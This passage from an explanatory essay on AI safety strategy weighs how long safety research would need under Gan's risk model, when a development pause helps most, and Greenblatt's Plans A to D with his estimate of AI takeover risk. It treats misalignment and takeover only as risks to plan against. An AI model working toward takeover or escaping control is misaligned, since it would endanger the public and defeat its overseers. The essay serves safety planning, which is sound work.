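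Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much time safety research would need if a government wanted to keep the danger below about 5 per cent a month. Safety knowledge would have to reduce the final model's danger by a factor of about 57, which would take at least 17 months with every chip used for safety research. To keep a rival from catching up, the government also wants to finish no more than a year late, which gives it 30 months in all. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, no timetable can meet both goals.

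One plan that could work is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace, while still using all spare computing power for safety. This would meet both goals if research were at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the risk of catastrophe would be 8 per cent instead of 75 per cent. But customers would get no AI services for 30 months, which few companies would accept.

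Extra time does not help if the research achieves nothing. Gan finds that, in that case, one plan to slow development by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer using dangerous models.

### Do stronger models make safety research more productive?

The main argument for speed is that a month of safety research will achieve more with a stronger model. Gan's equation allows for this, since the yield of research can change as AI becomes more capable. But *Agreements Have a Clock* keeps the yield constant in its calculations, which assumes that the argument for speed is wrong.

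With a constant yield, it is best to pause early. The benefit of a short delay, per month, is roughly

(knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger while waiting

At the start of Gan's scenario, the danger still ahead adds up to 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, a month of delay at that point is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 15, AI is halfway up Gan's scale of capability. The danger still ahead has fallen to about 1.04, and waiting is riskier because the current model is already dangerous. A month of delay is now worth 0.086 × 1.04 − 0.053, or about 0.036. It would be worth as much as at the start only if the stronger model made safety research about 1.9 times as productive.

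This is a problem for plans like Aschenbrenner's, in which the leader races ahead and stops for six months at the most critical stage. In Gan's scenario, a pause with safety research at its usual level does more harm than good if it begins after about month 16. A very dangerous model would remain in use during the pause, and there would be little development left for the research to make safer. The leader could reduce this danger by taking the model out of use while researchers studied it.

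In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan also tests what happens if the yield rises. The table shows the best time to begin a 12-month pause in which computing power for capability research is used for safety work instead. Knowledge may also lose some of its value, because a method that works on an early model may not work on a later one.

| Yield at the end compared with the start | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Fall in risk if the pause begins at once | Fall in risk if it begins in the best month |
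|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Delaying a pause until models are stronger is therefore justified only if those models make research more productive and early lessons lose much of their value. Even then, pausing at the best time reduces the risk by only about three points more than pausing immediately, while either pause reduces it by at least 44 points.

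Supporters of speed can fairly object that a threefold increase is arbitrary. If automated researchers made safety work 50 times as productive, going further before stopping could be much more attractive. Gan's scenario also begins with an AI that can do all software engineering, so it does not show that stopping at a much weaker model would be wise. Amodei's view that researchers could learn little from the models of 2023 suggests that they can already learn a good deal more from newer ones.

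Researchers could begin to measure this by giving the same ten faults to automated researchers built from older and newer models and comparing how much each fixed in the same number of hours. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues all used Claude Opus 4.8, so they cannot show how quickly such researchers are improving. A fair test would also include some faults without ready-made benchmarks, since models might improve quickly at routine repairs but slowly at explaining anything new.

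For now, the evidence favours studying each new model before using it to build the next. This gives researchers access to the newest failures and time to work on them. Amodei's waiting period would allow both, since it exempts safety work. A slowdown hinders understanding mainly when it keeps researchers away from new models, or lasts so long that the models they can study no longer resemble the most dangerous ones elsewhere.

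### How much time would make a difference?

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has tried to judge how much a longer lead would help. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out what people could do with different amounts of time and political support:

| Plan | Time for safety work | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
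| A | 10 years | Countries cooperate closely, invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
| B | 1 to 3 years | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety |
| C | 2 to 9 months | A leading company uses its own lead, then quickly hands work over to AI systems, perhaps with rough methods |
| D | Little or none | A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power |

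Greenblatt has guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be around 20 per cent even if Anthropic had a three-month lead. He thinks a lead of two or three years would make the risk substantially lower if the company spent it well on safety. These are one researcher's judgements, which no experiment could confirm in advance. He also doubts that today's methods would work on AI far more capable than people, so he expects much of the benefit of a longer lead to depend on using AI to improve safety research during that time.

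Like Gan's model, his guesses imply that a few months would leave much of the danger in place. The two or three years he hopes for are four to six times the current American lead over China, so the United States could probably get that much time only if China slowed down too.
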